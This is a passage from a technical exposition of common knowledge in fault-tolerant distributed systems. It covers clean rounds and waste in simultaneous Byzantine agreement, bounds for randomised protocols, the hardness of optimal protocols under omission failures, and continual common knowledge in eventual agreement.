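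Suppose the processes decide 0 in situation 1. Process 1 has the same local state in situation 2, so it decides 0 there too, and process 3 must decide 0 at the same time. Process 3 has the same local state in situation 3, so it decides 0 there, and so must process 1. The same reasoning applies along the rest of the chain, so all three processes decide 0 in situation 10, which violates validity because they all started with 1.

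The argument requires the processes to decide simultaneously. If they could decide at different times, process 1 would still decide 0 in situation 2, but process 3 could wait for another message from process 1 before deciding. We could not then conclude that anyone decides 0 in situation 3.

### One crash for every round

With more possible crashes, similar chains exist at later times. Suppose there are four processes, two of which may crash, and they have exchanged their local states for two rounds without any failure. We can change process 1's initial value as follows:

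1. Remove process 1's round 2 messages one at a time. A process that misses one of them has no time to tell anyone by time 2, so at each step some other nonfaulty process notices nothing.
2. Remove process 1's round 1 message to process 2. This takes more work, because process 2 would report the missing message in round 2. We therefore first let process 2 crash in round 2, removing its messages one at a time. Nobody then hears its report, and we can remove the message from process 1. Afterwards we restore process 2's messages one at a time.
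3. Do the same for process 1's round 1 messages to processes 3 and 4.
4. Process 1 has now sent nothing at all, so no other process can tell what value it had. Change the value, then reverse all the earlier steps.

At most two processes are faulty in any of these runs. In general, a chain of this kind at time m needs at most one crash for each of the m rounds. If m ≤ t, the t allowed crashes are enough to connect every failure-free run to every other, including those in which all processes start with 0 and those in which all start with 1. Therefore, neither ∃0 nor ∃1 is common knowledge in a failure-free run before time t+1. The construction requires t ≤ n − 2, so that whenever one nonfaulty process misses a message, another nonfaulty process does not notice.

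Computer scientists knew a weaker form of this bound before anyone analysed the problem with epistemic logic. Fischer and Lynch had proved that t+1 rounds are necessary in the worst case under Byzantine failures, and Lamport and Fischer (1982) extended the result to crashes in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*. Moses (1986) wrote in *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that many people misread the worst-case bound to mean that SBA can never finish earlier. No protocol known at the time finished in fewer than t+1 rounds.

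### Clean rounds

A round is clean if no failure becomes distributed knowledge among the survivors in that round. Under crash failures, this means that any crash a survivor discovers in the round was already known to some survivor before the round.

A round can be clean even if a process crashes in it, provided that no survivor notices the crash during that round. For example, the process may stop just after sending all of its messages for the round. The survivors discover the crash in the next round, when they receive nothing from that process, so the next round is not clean even if no process crashes in it.

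After a clean round, all survivors know the same facts about the initial values. If a survivor did not receive a message from a process that had not crashed when the round began, the survivor would discover a new crash, and the round would not be clean. In a clean round, every survivor therefore receives the local states of all the processes that had not crashed when the round began. After the round, every survivor knows everything about the initial values that was distributed knowledge before it.

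The survivors can also lose distributed knowledge of the initial values but cannot gain it, because crashed processes send nothing more. For example, if process 1 alone started with 0 and crashes before sending anything, the survivors will never know that there was a 0.

A clean round is not enough for a decision, because the processes may not know that it was clean. In situation 1 of the three-process example, round 1 is clean, but process 1 considers situation 2 possible, where process 3 has discovered a crash.

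Suppose it is *common knowledge* that a clean round has occurred, and some fact φ about the initial values is distributed knowledge. The survivors must have had distributed knowledge of φ before the clean round, since they cannot have gained it later. Every survivor has therefore known φ since that round. Each also knows that φ is distributed knowledge and that it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred. By the induction rule, φ is common knowledge.

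Every round that is not clean accounts for at least one of the t possible crashes, so at least one of the first t+1 rounds must be clean. The processes can work this out in advance, so at time t+1 it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred. Each survivor knows its own initial value, so at least one of ∃0 and ∃1 is distributed knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge at time t+1. SBA is therefore always possible at time t+1, and in failure-free runs with t ≤ n − 2 no protocol can achieve it sooner.

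### Waste

To delay a decision as long as possible, an adversary who controls the crashes must prevent clean rounds. One newly discovered crash is enough to keep a round from being clean, so any further crashes discovered in the same round are wasted.

Let F(m) be the number of crashed processes that at least one survivor knows to have crashed at time m. The waste W of a run is the greatest excess of F(m) over m:

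W = max over all m ≥ 0 of (F(m) − m).

W is never negative, because F(0) − 0 = 0, and it is at most t − 1. It depends only on the failure pattern, not on the initial values. Dwork and Moses proved that if t ≤ n − 2, the decision condition first holds at time

t + 1 − W.

We first show that the processes need not wait longer than this. Let k be the last time at which the excess equals W, so that F(k) = k + W. Round k+1 must be clean, because a newly discovered crash in that round would keep the excess at W or above. At most t processes can crash, so k + W ≤ t, and the clean round ends by time t+1−W.

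Before this clean round, the survivors had distributed knowledge that the waste was at least W, so every survivor knows it afterwards. The same argument applies to every run with waste W or more, so in all these runs every survivor knows at time t+1−W that the waste is at least W. By the induction rule, this is common knowledge, and so is the fact that a clean round has occurred. Therefore ∃0 or ∃1 is common knowledge too.

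No decision can be made before time t+1−W, because enough crashes remain to build a chain of runs. At any time m before then, the waste W is at most t − m. The survivors have therefore discovered at most k + t − m crashes by any time k ≤ m, so at least m − k more could still happen, one for each round from time k to time m. This lets us undo the crashes in the actual run one at a time, starting with the last discovered, until we reach a failure-free run. The earlier construction then connects this run to every other failure-free run, so neither ∃0 nor ∃1 is common knowledge at time m.

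If t = n − 1, the condition holds one round earlier, at time t − W. The chain breaks down because there may be only one survivor, with no other surviving process to disagree with. Suppose that there are two processes, one of which may crash, and each receives the other's value in round 1. Process 1 knows that if it is nonfaulty, its value reached process 2. Process 2 likewise knows that if it is nonfaulty, its value reached process 1, so they can decide at time 1 instead of time 2. The formula T + 1 − W, where T is the smaller of t and n − 2, covers both t = n − 1 and smaller values of t.

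### An example with twelve processes

Suppose that n = 12 and t = 5. The decision time is then 6 − W.

| Crashes discovered | W | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| One in each of rounds 1 to 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Three in round 2, none later | 1 | 5 |
| Three in round 1, none later | 2 | 4 |
| Two in round 1 and three in round 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Five in round 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the survivors discover three crashes in round 1, only two more are possible, so at least one of rounds 2, 3 and 4 must be clean. If no more processes crash, round 2 is clean, but the processes cannot decide at time 2 because each must consider that another may have just discovered a fourth crash.

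The time of the decision depends on when the survivors discover the crashes, not when the crashes happen. In the third row, the three processes may have crashed in round 1 after sending all of their messages. The survivors do not discover the crashes until round 2, so they decide one round later.

In the last row, it is enough for one process to discover all five crashes. At time 1 the other survivors may know nothing about them. But no further crash is possible, so this process's message reaches all the other survivors in round 2. At time 2 they all know about the five crashes and know that everyone else has received the same message. All survivors now have the same information about the initial values, and this is common knowledge.

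### Why early failures help

The processes decide sooner when crashes happen early because the limit t is common knowledge. Every crash they discover leaves fewer that can still happen, so they have fewer situations to consider.

Fagin and colleagues consider this a weakness of models with a fixed limit t on failures. In such a model, t crashes in round 1 are good news for the nonfaulty processes, because the crashes prove that nothing else will go wrong. In practice, so many crashes would be a reason to expect more. They still defend the limit, because a specification often requires a program to work only up to some number of failures. If the designers choose the limit well, the model leaves out only extremely unlikely runs.

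Moses also considers other assumptions about reliability. If at most k consecutive rounds can fail to be clean, a clean round is certain by time k+1, however many processes may crash in total. If crashes always come at least two at a time, t/2 + 1 rounds are enough. If at most t processes crash and at most one crashes in any round, SBA takes t+1 rounds in *every* run, even though the limit per round seems to make the system more reliable. This is because the limit excludes exactly those failure patterns that would have allowed an earlier decision.

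### A protocol that counts crashes

The formula leads to a practical protocol. At each time m, a process does the following:

1. For every time k up to m, it counts the processes that it now knows had crashed by time k, and subtracts k. The largest result is its estimate of the waste.
2. If the estimate is at least T + 1 − m, it decides 0 if it knows that some process started with 0, and otherwise it decides 1.
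3. If the estimate is lower, it sends what it knows to all the others and continues.

The processes choose the same value because by the time they decide, they all know the same facts about the initial values. The calculation takes only polynomial time in n and doesn't require searching all possible histories for chains. The messages can also be short. Moses notes that a process only needs to report what it knows about the initial values and the failure pattern, which takes on the order of n + t log n bits.

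This protocol is optimal because it decides as soon as the necessary common knowledge exists. However, it saves no time in runs without crashes, which are presumably the most common in a reliable system.

### Bivalent agreement

Some simultaneous decisions never need t+1 rounds. Dwork and Moses illustrate this with bivalent agreement, which replaces only the validity condition of SBA. The new condition requires only that the processes decide 0 in at least one run of the protocol and 1 in at least one other, so the decision need not depend on the initial values.

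The processes can solve this problem in two rounds. They send everything they know, then decide 0 if they know that t processes crashed in round 1, and decide 1 otherwise. If the survivors together discovered t crashes in round 1, no more processes can crash, so all the survivors learn of the t crashes in round 2. If they discovered fewer, no process can know that t processes crashed in round 1. So at time 2 it is common knowledge which case holds.

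This protocol disproved what Moses describes as a folk conjecture, that any nontrivial simultaneous action takes t+1 rounds in the worst case. If t ≤ n − 2, two rounds is also the minimum. But if at most one process can crash in each round, even bivalent agreement takes t+1 rounds in every run.

Weak Byzantine agreement requires validity only in failure-free runs, but it is no faster than SBA. Before time t+1−W, every run with the same or lower waste is connected to the failure-free runs, so the processes do not have common knowledge that a failure has occurred. The validity condition for failure-free runs therefore still constrains their decision.

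### Flipping coins does not help

Randomised protocols, which can speed up many tasks in distributed computing, cannot beat the t+1 bound for SBA. Coan and Dwork (1991) proved this in *Simultaneity is harder than agreement*, and the full proof also appears in Coan's thesis, *Achieving Consensus in Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computer Systems* (Coan, 1987).

Coan and Dwork prove that, when t ≤ n − 2, no correct process decides before time t+1 in any "normal" run, whatever the results of the coin flips. A run is normal if, for every m up to t, at most m processes have crashed by the end of round m, so all failure-free runs are normal. The proof covers an undemanding version of the problem, which has the validity condition of weak Byzantine agreement and doesn't require the processes ever to decide. It also assumes a weak adversary that must choose the crashes in advance, without seeing the inputs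 or the coin flips. The bound therefore also holds for stricter problems and stronger adversaries.

As in the coordinated attack problem, the proof uses the fact that fixing the results of all coin flips makes a randomised protocol deterministic. If a randomised protocol decided before time t+1 in some normal run, fixing that run's coin flips would give a deterministic protocol that still satisfies the specification and decides before t+1, which is impossible.

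The same step extends Dwork and Moses's bound. Once the coin flips are fixed, an SBA protocol cannot decide before time T + 1 − W, so coin flips do not allow an earlier decision in runs with many early crashes either. This reasoning does not cover protocols that may, with small probability, disagree or decide at different times.

Coan and Dwork also extend their bound to the firing squad problem, in which all correct processes must fire together after an outside signal. They construct an agreement protocol for the values 1 and 2 by running two copies of a firing squad protocol in parallel, one for each value. Each process uses coin flips to simulate outside signals, but only in the copy for its own initial value. The processes decide the value whose copy fires first, or 1 if both fire together. If all processes start with the same value, the other copy never receives a signal, so it never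 fires. If the firing squad protocol fired too early, the agreement protocol built from it would therefore violate the bound.

Coan argues that these results remove much of the incentive to design simultaneous protocols that sometimes stop before time t+1, because such protocols can stop early only after an unusually large number of early crashes. The paper's title refers to the contrast with eventual agreement, for which some randomised protocols finish in two rounds in some normal runs, however large t is.

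## What changes when faulty processes lose messages instead of crashing?

A process that crashes sends nothing more, so the survivors only have to count crashes. A process with omission failures may lose one message and then work normally for several rounds, and its messages may still contain useful information even after the others learn it is faulty. Moses and Tuttle worked out when common knowledge arises in such systems for a whole class of problems. The answer depends heavily on whether the sender or the receiver is at fault for a lost message.

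### From the specification to a program

In a simultaneous choice problem, the nonfaulty processes choose an action together. They must perform an action a if the condition pro(a) holds and must not if con(a) holds. Both conditions may depend only on the failure pattern and the inputs, which can include outside signals that arrive during the run.

The firing squad problem has a single action, "fire". Its pro condition is that a nonfaulty process receives a start signal, and its con condition is that no process receives one. If signals reach only faulty processes, neither condition holds, and the nonfaulty processes may fire or not.

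The first step of Moses and Tuttle's method is to derive from the specification when it permits each action:

enabled(aᵢ) = ¬con(aᵢ) ∧ ¬pro(aⱼ) for every other action aⱼ.

For the firing squad, enabled(fire) means that some process receives a start signal. The resulting program has the same form as the one for simultaneous Byzantine agreement (SBA), but tests for common knowledge of the enabled conditions. The optimality proof also applies, so this program is an optimum for every simultaneous choice problem that has a solution.

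The second step, where the failure model matters, is to replace the tests for common knowledge with computations on the local state. Moses and Tuttle assume that t ≤ n − 2 and that the conditions are easy to check. The second assumption excludes artificial problems, such as one in which firing depends on whether a computer program ever halts.

### The communication graph

A process can record everything it learns in a communication graph. The graph has one node for each process at each time, with an edge from process i at time m−1 to process j at time m if i's message to j arrives in round m. Labels on the nodes show the initial values and any outside signals.

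Each process knows only part of this graph. To find process j's part at time m, we start at j's node for time m and follow all edges backwards. If an edge into one of the nodes in this part is missing, j knows that the corresponding message was lost. Under sending omissions, j also knows that the sender is faulty.

### The test for sending omissions

The following procedure lets a process p work out at time m what is common knowledge:

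1. Let Z be the set of processes that p knows to be faulty.
2. Let G be the set of all processes outside Z, and let k = m − (t + 1 − |Z|), where |Z| is the number of processes in Z.
3. Replace Z with the set of processes that the members of G could prove faulty at time k if they pooled their graphs. If k is negative, Z becomes empty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Z stops changing.

We use "core" to mean the pooled graphs of the final group G at the final time k. If k is negative, the core is empty. Moses and Tuttle proved that a fact about the inputs is common knowledge at time m exactly if it follows from the core. The same holds for the fact that some failure has occurred. The processes should therefore fire as soon as the core contains a start signal.

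To see why the procedure looks back to time k, suppose f processes are faulty in a run. As with crashes, we can build chains of runs by adding failures and later removing them. We need no extra failures to change what a faulty process does in the last round, and one more for each round before that. The t − f unused failures therefore let us change its behaviour in the last t + 1 − f rounds. In particular, a chain leads to a run in which all the faulty processes send nothing after time k = m − (t + 1 − f).

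In this new run, evidence that only faulty processes have at time k never reaches the nonfaulty processes. Another step in the chain can therefore remove every failure that the nonfaulty processes could not jointly prove at time k. With fewer faulty processes, more of the allowed failures are unused, so we can repeat the argument with an earlier k, and the core contains what no such chain can change.

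Conversely, the core is the same at every point a chain can reach. Each process can compute the core from its own local state, and all processes get the same result. Two neighbouring points in a chain share a process with the same local state, so they have the same core.

The computation is fast because each step only involves looking for missing edges. Z never grows after the first step, so at most t+1 repetitions are needed.

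### An example with four processes

Suppose n = 4 and t = 2. Every message arrives except process 1's message to process 2 in round 1 and process 2's message to process 3 in round 2. Process 4 receives a start signal during round 2.

| Test at time | Process running the test | First Z | First k | Next Z | Next k | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 or 4 | {1} | 0 | empty | −1 | empty |
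| 2 | 3 | {2} | 0 | empty | −1 | empty |
| 3 | any | {1, 2} | 2 | {1, 2} | 2 | graphs of processes 3 and 4 at time 2 |

At time 2, process 3 knows that process 2 is faulty but not that process 1 is, because process 2's message about process 1's failure was lost. The other processes know only about that failure. All of them still get the same result, since no process could have proved any failure at time 0.

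At time 3, every process knows about both failures. The procedure then determines what processes 3 and 4 could have proved together at time 2. At that time, process 4 knew that process 1 was faulty, and process 3 knew that process 2 was faulty, so Z does not change. Process 4's graph at time 2 contains the start signal, and all four processes fire at time 3.

They fire one round after the signal arrives. If no messages had been lost, Z would have been empty and k would have been m − 3, so the signal would not have entered the core until time 5. In general, the processes fire between 1 and t+1 rounds after the first signal, and SBA takes between 2 and t+1 rounds. As with crashes, the processes can act early only if they discover many failures early. In runs where the only failures are crashes, facts about the inputs become common knowledge at the same times as in the crash model.

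In this example, the faulty processes 1 and 2 fire with the others. Moses and Tuttle show that faulty processes always do so under sending omissions if every process uses the procedure. All processes can then stop sending messages as soon as they have acted.

In SBA, the processes can also use the core to decide on the value that occurs most often in it, instead of always giving 0 priority. If more than (n + t)/2 processes start with the same value, this rule always chooses that value. With ten processes and t = 3, seven processes with the same value are enough. No protocol can always choose the majority value, because some processes may never manage to send theirs.

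### Receiving omissions

If faulty processes can only fail to *receive* messages, the test becomes trivial. Even faulty processes send all their messages, and nonfaulty processes receive every message sent to them, so at time m every nonfaulty process has the complete communication graph up to time m−1. By the induction rule, everything in that graph is common knowledge among the nonfaulty processes.

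Under receiving omissions, the nonfaulty processes can fire exactly one round after the first start signal, and SBA takes a single round, however large t is. Under sending omissions, both can take t+1 rounds. The two models differ only in whether the sender or the receiver is at fault when a message is lost. Moses and Tuttle take this sensitivity as a sign that the sending-omission model is not robust.

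The faulty processes do less well under receiving omissions. A process that receives no messages may never find out that it should fire. It may also never be able to stop sending, even after the others have fired, because for all it knows, nobody has received a signal yet and it will be the first to get one and have to tell the others.

### Why general omissions make the test hard

With general omissions, a lost message shows only that the sender or the receiver is faulty. Suppose messages from process 1 to process 2 and from process 2 to process 3 get lost. Process 2 may be the only faulty process, or processes 1 and 3 may be faulty and process 2 not.

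If we draw a line between the sender and receiver of every lost message, the set of faulty processes must include at least one end of each line. Mathematicians call such a set a vertex cover. To work out how many failures have certainly occurred, a process has to find the size of the smallest vertex cover.

This problem is NP-hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

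The fact that one way of running the test involves a hard problem does not yet prove that the test itself is hard. Moses and Tuttle prove this by showing how a fast test would find smallest vertex covers. Take any graph H with a vertex cover of size c, and ask whether H also has one of size c − 1. They translate this question into a run with t = c + 2. For the firing squad, a version of the run looks like this:

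- There is one process for each node of H. In round 1, messages between two of these processes get lost exactly if a line joins their nodes.
- Two more processes work normally in round 1 but send nothing in rounds 2 and 3.
- A further t+1 processes never fail, and one of them has a start signal at time 0.

The two silent processes must be faulty, because otherwise all t+1 reliable processes would have to be faulty. Suppose H has no cover of size c − 1. Then at least c of the processes that represent nodes are also faulty, for a total of t. By time 2, the reliable processes can jointly prove this, and therefore that they are all nonfaulty. Their round 3 messages are then certain to reach every nonfaulty process, and the start signal is common knowledge at time 3.

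If H does have a cover of size c − 1, one of the t failures may be unused. This is enough to build a chain to a run in which no process receives a signal. The processes should therefore fire at time 3 exactly if H has no cover of size c − 1. By asking the same question for smaller and smaller values of c, we can find the smallest cover. (The few cases too small for this construction are easy to check directly.)

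Replacing the test for common knowledge with another method does not avoid the difficulty, because every optimum protocol fires at the same times as the program with the test. If an optimum protocol's computations took only polynomial time, we could simulate it on the run above in polynomial time and answer the question about H by checking whether it fires by time 3. So unless P = NP, no optimum protocol for the firing squad, SBA or any other natural simultaneous choice problem is efficient under general omissions.

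This is a worst-case result, and the proof requires t to grow with the size of the graph. It does not apply if t is fixed or grows only as fast as log n.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Moses and Tuttle also consider a variant of general omissions in which a process that misses a message can tell whether it or the sender is at fault. Messages can be lost in the same ways as before, but each loss that a process learns of now identifies a faulty process. The procedure for sending omissions therefore works again, provided that a nonfaulty process runs it. It takes polynomial time, so efficient optimum protocols exist for this variant. The test is therefore hard under ordinary general omissions because processes do not know who is at fault, not because faulty processes can lose both the messages they send and those sent to them.

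Moses and Tuttle left open exactly how hard the test is. Their method for general omissions searches for chains of runs, keeping only a few communication graphs in memory at a time. It needs only polynomial memory, which puts the test in the class PSPACE, but it may take exponential time.

In 2009, Moses found a new characterisation of common knowledge under general omissions, which led to a much better optimum protocol for SBA. Between rounds, each process does polynomial computation and makes a constant number of calls to an NP oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. The task is NP-hard, so a protocol could not avoid such calls unless P = NP.

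It is also NP-hard to guarantee that the processes act within a constant number of rounds, or a constant factor, of the optimum time. Efficient SBA protocols exist, even for more malicious failures, but they cannot always come close to the optimum time. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)*, mention this hardness as one reason practical protocols often send less than full information.

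### When faulty processes must act consistently

The problems so far don't restrict what faulty processes do. In the firing squad problem, for example, a faulty process may fire alone. But processes with omission failures still follow their protocol, so it is reasonable to restrict their actions too. In *Common Knowledge and Consistent Simultaneous Coordination*, Neiger and Tuttle (1990) require any action a faulty process takes to be consistent with those of the nonfaulty processes. Uniform SBA has this requirement.

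In all such problems, any process that acts, even a faulty one, must know that the nonfaulty processes are acting too. Common knowledge must therefore be defined using ordinary knowledge (K) instead of belief relative to being nonfaulty (B).

A process that links two points in a chain must be nonfaulty at the first point but may be faulty at the second. This allows more chains, so fewer facts are common knowledge.

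Neiger and Tuttle found that the two kinds of common knowledge are often equivalent, and that when they are, simple changes to the earlier protocols solve the consistent problems as fast as possible. Under sending omissions, the procedure above already makes all processes act together. Under receiving omissions, a process that misses a message knows it is faulty, so it can refrain from acting. Bazzi and Neiger (1992), in *Possibility and the complexity of achieving fault-tolerant coordination*, extended the comparison of the two kinds of problem to asynchronous systems.

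In one failure model, however, Neiger and Tuttle showed that consistent problems have no solution, even in runs without failures. To see how this happens with general omissions when n ≤ 2t, we can divide the processes into two groups, A and B, with at most t members each, so either whole group may be faulty. Suppose that in some failure-free run all processes fire at time m.

1. Remove all messages from A to B in round m. The members of A notice nothing, so they still fire. The members of B cannot rule out that A is at fault and that they themselves are nonfaulty. In that case they would have to fire with A, so they do fire.
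2. Remove all messages from B to A in round m. Now the members of B notice nothing, and by the same argument the members of A must fire with them.
3. Do the same for round m−1, then for round m−2, and so on back to round 1. Nobody can report the missing messages to the other group, because all later messages between the groups are already gone.
4. Remove any start signals that members of A received. The members of B notice nothing and still fire, so A must fire too. Then do the same for B.

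All the processes now fire although none received a signal, which the specification forbids. The two groups are in the same position as the two generals, who can never attack because any message may get lost.

This argument fails for the original problem. In step 1, B has to fire because A might be the faulty group, but the original specification allows A to fire alone if A is faulty.

Moses and Tuttle appear to have overlooked this difference in one of their theorems. The theorem states that if n ≤ 2t, a fact can be common knowledge at time 2 under general omissions only if it holds at time 2 in every run. Their proof changes which group is at fault for the lost messages, but their definition of common knowledge does not permit this step because no process is nonfaulty in both cases. The earlier example of two pairs of processes that never hear from each other is a counterexample, with n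 = 4 and t = 2. At time 2, the nonfaulty pair has common knowledge that some process started with 0, which is not true in every run. The theorem does hold for the stronger kind of common knowledge that consistent problems require.

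## What must a process know to decide when others may decide later?

Under eventual Byzantine agreement (EBA), the nonfaulty processes must still decide on the same value, but they need not do so in the same round. A process that has enough information can decide without waiting for the others to get it.

### Decision times that depend on actual failures

Dolev, Reischuk and Strong (1990) showed in *Early Stopping in Byzantine Agreement* that letting processes decide at different times can save rounds. Let f be the number of processes that fail in a run, which may be much smaller than the limit t. They proved that if t < n − 1, every algorithm for simultaneous Byzantine agreement (SBA) takes t + 1 rounds in some run without failures. For eventual Byzantine agreement (EBA), they proved a lower bound of min(t + 1, f + 2) rounds and gave an algorithm that achieves it if t is of the order of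 √n. With t = 10 and no failures, the bounds are 11 rounds for SBA and 2 for EBA.

When processes fail only by crashing, a simple test shows how the decision time can depend on f. Suppose every process sends everything it knows, and process i hears from exactly the same processes in rounds m−1 and m. Any process that i did not hear from in round m−1 had already crashed, so it sent nothing in round m. So i heard from every process that sent anything in round m. No running process knows more about the initial values than i does, so i can safely decide 0 if it has seen a 0, and 1 otherwise.

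Each round in which i hears from fewer processes than before reveals at least one more crash. This can happen at most f times, so by time f + 1 there is a round in which i hears from as many processes as before, and i can then decide. (In round 1, i can decide if it hears from everyone.) According to Castañeda and colleagues, efficient early-stopping protocols typically use this test. In their protocols for EBA under crashes, a process also decides by time f + 1. It can stop one round after deciding, or at time t + 1 if that is earlier, so it runs for at most min(t + 1, f + 2) rounds.

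When i passes the test, it does not learn whether the others have passed it too. For SBA, i would have to wait until this was common knowledge. SBA therefore finishes early only after many early crashes, while EBA can finish early whenever there are few crashes.

### Why EBA has no optimum protocol

SBA has a protocol that no other protocol beats in any run, at least for crashes and omissions. Moses and Tuttle observed that EBA has no such optimum. Two simple protocols are enough to prove this. The first, which we will call the 0-first protocol, works for crashes and sending omissions:

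- A process that starts with 0 decides 0 at time 0 and tells all the others.
- A process that hears that another process has just decided 0 also decides 0, and tells all the others in the next round.
- A process that has still not decided 0 at time t + 1 decides 1.

To check agreement, suppose that a nonfaulty process decides 0 by time t. All the other nonfaulty processes hear about it by time t + 1 and decide 0 too. If a nonfaulty process decides 0 only at time t + 1, the news must have passed through t + 1 different processes, which decided 0 at times 0, 1, …, t. At least one of them is nonfaulty, so the first case applies. Validity holds because every decision on 0 can be traced to a process that started with 0, and a process that decides 1 must itself have started with 1.

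The 1-first protocol is the 0-first protocol with the two values swapped. Suppose some EBA protocol Q dominates both, and consider a run without failures in which process 1 starts with 0 and process 2 starts with 1. Process 1 decides at time 0 under the 0-first protocol, so it must also decide at time 0 under Q. Process 2 must decide at time 0 under Q as well, because it does so under the 1-first protocol.

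Validity, not dominance, determines which values they choose. At time 0, process 1 knows only its own value, so it makes the same decision as in the run where all processes start with 0, and validity requires that decision to be 0. By the same argument, process 2 must decide 1. Both are nonfaulty, so Q violates agreement.

Moses and Tuttle gave a different argument that there is no optimum EBA protocol. For every combination of inputs and failures, at least one of the 0-first and 1-first protocols finishes by time 2. This is because every run has at least one nonfaulty process, which starts with some value v. Under the v-first protocol, that process decides at time 0 and all the other nonfaulty processes decide by time 1. An optimum protocol would therefore have to finish by time 2 in every run, but if t > 1, every EBA protocol takes longer than that in some run.

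They ended their paper by asking what kind of optimality is possible for eventual coordination. In *A Characterization of Eventual Byzantine Agreement* (2001), Halpern, Moses and Waarts proposed looking for an optimal protocol instead of an optimum, which would decide at least as early as every other protocol in every run. Any protocol that decides earlier than an optimal one in some run must make some process decide later in another, so a designer still has to choose which runs to favour.

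### Two kinds of common knowledge that do not fit

For SBA, the right condition for deciding v was common knowledge that some process started with v, written C∃v. EBA does not require common knowledge. Under the 0-first protocol, a process that starts with 0 correctly decides 0 at time 0, when it knows nothing about the other processes' values and ∃0 is not common knowledge.

Eventual common knowledge, which allows processes to learn a fact at different times, is necessary for a decision but not sufficient. Suppose that failures are crashes, process 1 starts with 0 and process 2 with 1, and every process sends everything it knows. Process 1 knows at time 0 that if it is nonfaulty, its 0 will reach all the other nonfaulty processes, and ∃0 will be common knowledge by time t + 1. So process 1 already knows that, if it is nonfaulty, ∃0 is eventual common knowledge. Process 2 knows the same about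 ∃1. If this knowledge were enough for a decision, the two processes would decide different values.

Giving 0 priority, as in SBA, would not solve this, because process 2 may have to decide before it can find out whether any process started with 0.

A process that decides 0 must therefore be sure both that ∃0 holds and that no nonfaulty process decides 1, whether earlier, at the same time or later. Halpern, Moses and Waarts found a form of common knowledge that takes all these times into account.

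### Continual common knowledge

Let S be a group of processes whose membership may differ from point to point. In this section, "everyone in S knows φ" means that each member knows that if it belongs to S, φ holds. Continual common knowledge is defined like ordinary common knowledge, but with "at all times in the run, everyone in S knows" in place of "everyone in S knows". We write continual common knowledge of φ as C□φ.

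As with ordinary common knowledge, there is an equivalent definition in terms of chains. Alpturer and colleagues restate it for a general system. If the processes share a clock, it takes the following form. A run r′ is reachable from a run r if there are runs

r = r⁰, r¹, …, rᵏ = r′, with k ≥ 1,

and for each j < k there are a time mⱼ and a process iⱼ such that

- iⱼ has the same local state at (rʲ, mⱼ) and (rʲ⁺¹, mⱼ), and
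- iⱼ belongs to S at both of these points.

C□φ holds in r if and only if φ holds at all times in every run reachable from r. Each link in a chain can use a different time mⱼ, whereas ordinary common knowledge requires all the times to be equal. For example, a chain can enter a run at time 5 and leave it at time 2 through another process. This makes more runs reachable, so fewer facts are continual common knowledge.

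Two consequences of the definition matter for EBA. Continual common knowledge does not depend on the time, so it holds at every time in a run or at none. If S is empty throughout the run, no chain can start, so C□φ holds for every φ, even a false one.

### A chain that moves back in time

Suppose there are three processes, at most one of which may crash. They send everything they know in every round and decide by the 1-first protocol. Under crash failures, a process following this protocol decides 1 as soon as it sees a 1, and decides 0 at time 2 if it has not seen a 1 by then. The table shows four runs.

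| Run | Initial values of processes 1, 2, 3 | Failures | Decisions of the nonfaulty processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | process 1 crashes before sending anything | 2 and 3 decide 0 at time 2 |
| b | 1, 0, 0 | process 1 crashes after sending only to process 2 | 2 decides 1 at time 1, 3 decides 1 at time 2 |
| c | 1, 0, 0 | none | 1 decides 1 at time 0, 2 and 3 decide 1 at time 1 |
| d | 1, 1, 1 | none | all decide 1 at time 0 |

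Let N₁ be the group of nonfaulty processes that are deciding 1 or have already done so. We want to know whether ∃0 is continual common knowledge in N₁ in run b. It is not, because of this chain:

b —(process 2, time 1)— c —(process 1, time 0)— d

In both b and c, process 2 has received a 1 from process 1 and a 0 from process 3 by time 1. It decides 1 then, so it belongs to N₁. Process 1 is already deciding 1 at time 0, when it knows only its own value and so cannot distinguish c from d. No process started with 0 in d, so ∃0 is false there.

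The second link also shows that ∃0 is not continual common knowledge in N₁ in run c. Yet at time 2 of that run, ∃0 is ordinary common knowledge among the nonfaulty processes, as it always is by time t + 1 if they have seen a 0. By then process 1 has already decided 1, and when it decided, it could not rule out that all processes had started with 1.

### The condition for an optimal decision

Let N₀ be the group of nonfaulty processes that are deciding 0 or have already done so. We write C□₀ and C□₁ for continual common knowledge in N₀ and N₁, respectively. Let decᵢ(v) mean that process i is deciding v or has already decided it. As before, Bᵢφ means that i knows that if it is nonfaulty, φ holds.

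Halpern, Moses and Waarts proved that a full-information EBA protocol is optimal if and only if, at every point, each nonfaulty process i satisfies both of these conditions:

decᵢ(0) ⇔ Bᵢ(∃0 ∧ C□₁∃0 ∧ ¬decᵢ(1))

decᵢ(1) ⇔ Bᵢ(∃1 ∧ C□₀∃1 ∧ ¬decᵢ(0))

In words, a nonfaulty process has decided 0, or is deciding 0 now, exactly when two conditions hold. It has not decided 1, and it knows that, if it is nonfaulty, some process started with 0 and this fact is continual common knowledge among the nonfaulty processes that decide 1. The condition for deciding 1 is the same with the values swapped. Alpturer and colleagues restate the theorem for sending-omission failures.

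A decision on 0 depends on what the processes that decide 1 know. In the simplest case, no nonfaulty process decides 1 at any time in the run, so N₁ is always empty and C□₁∃0 holds automatically. Process i then only needs to know that there was a 0. The condition includes ∃0 separately because C□₁∃0 would not guarantee it in this case.

If a nonfaulty process decides 0 in a correct EBA protocol, agreement ensures that no nonfaulty process decides 1 in the same run, so the first condition always holds from left to right. In a protocol that is not optimal, the other direction fails because some process has the required knowledge but does not decide. In the 1-first protocol, for example, if all processes start with 0 and none fails, each knows at time 1 that all the values are 0, so nobody will ever decide 1. They could decide 0 immediately, but they wait until time t + 1.

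### Why no protocol can decide before the condition holds

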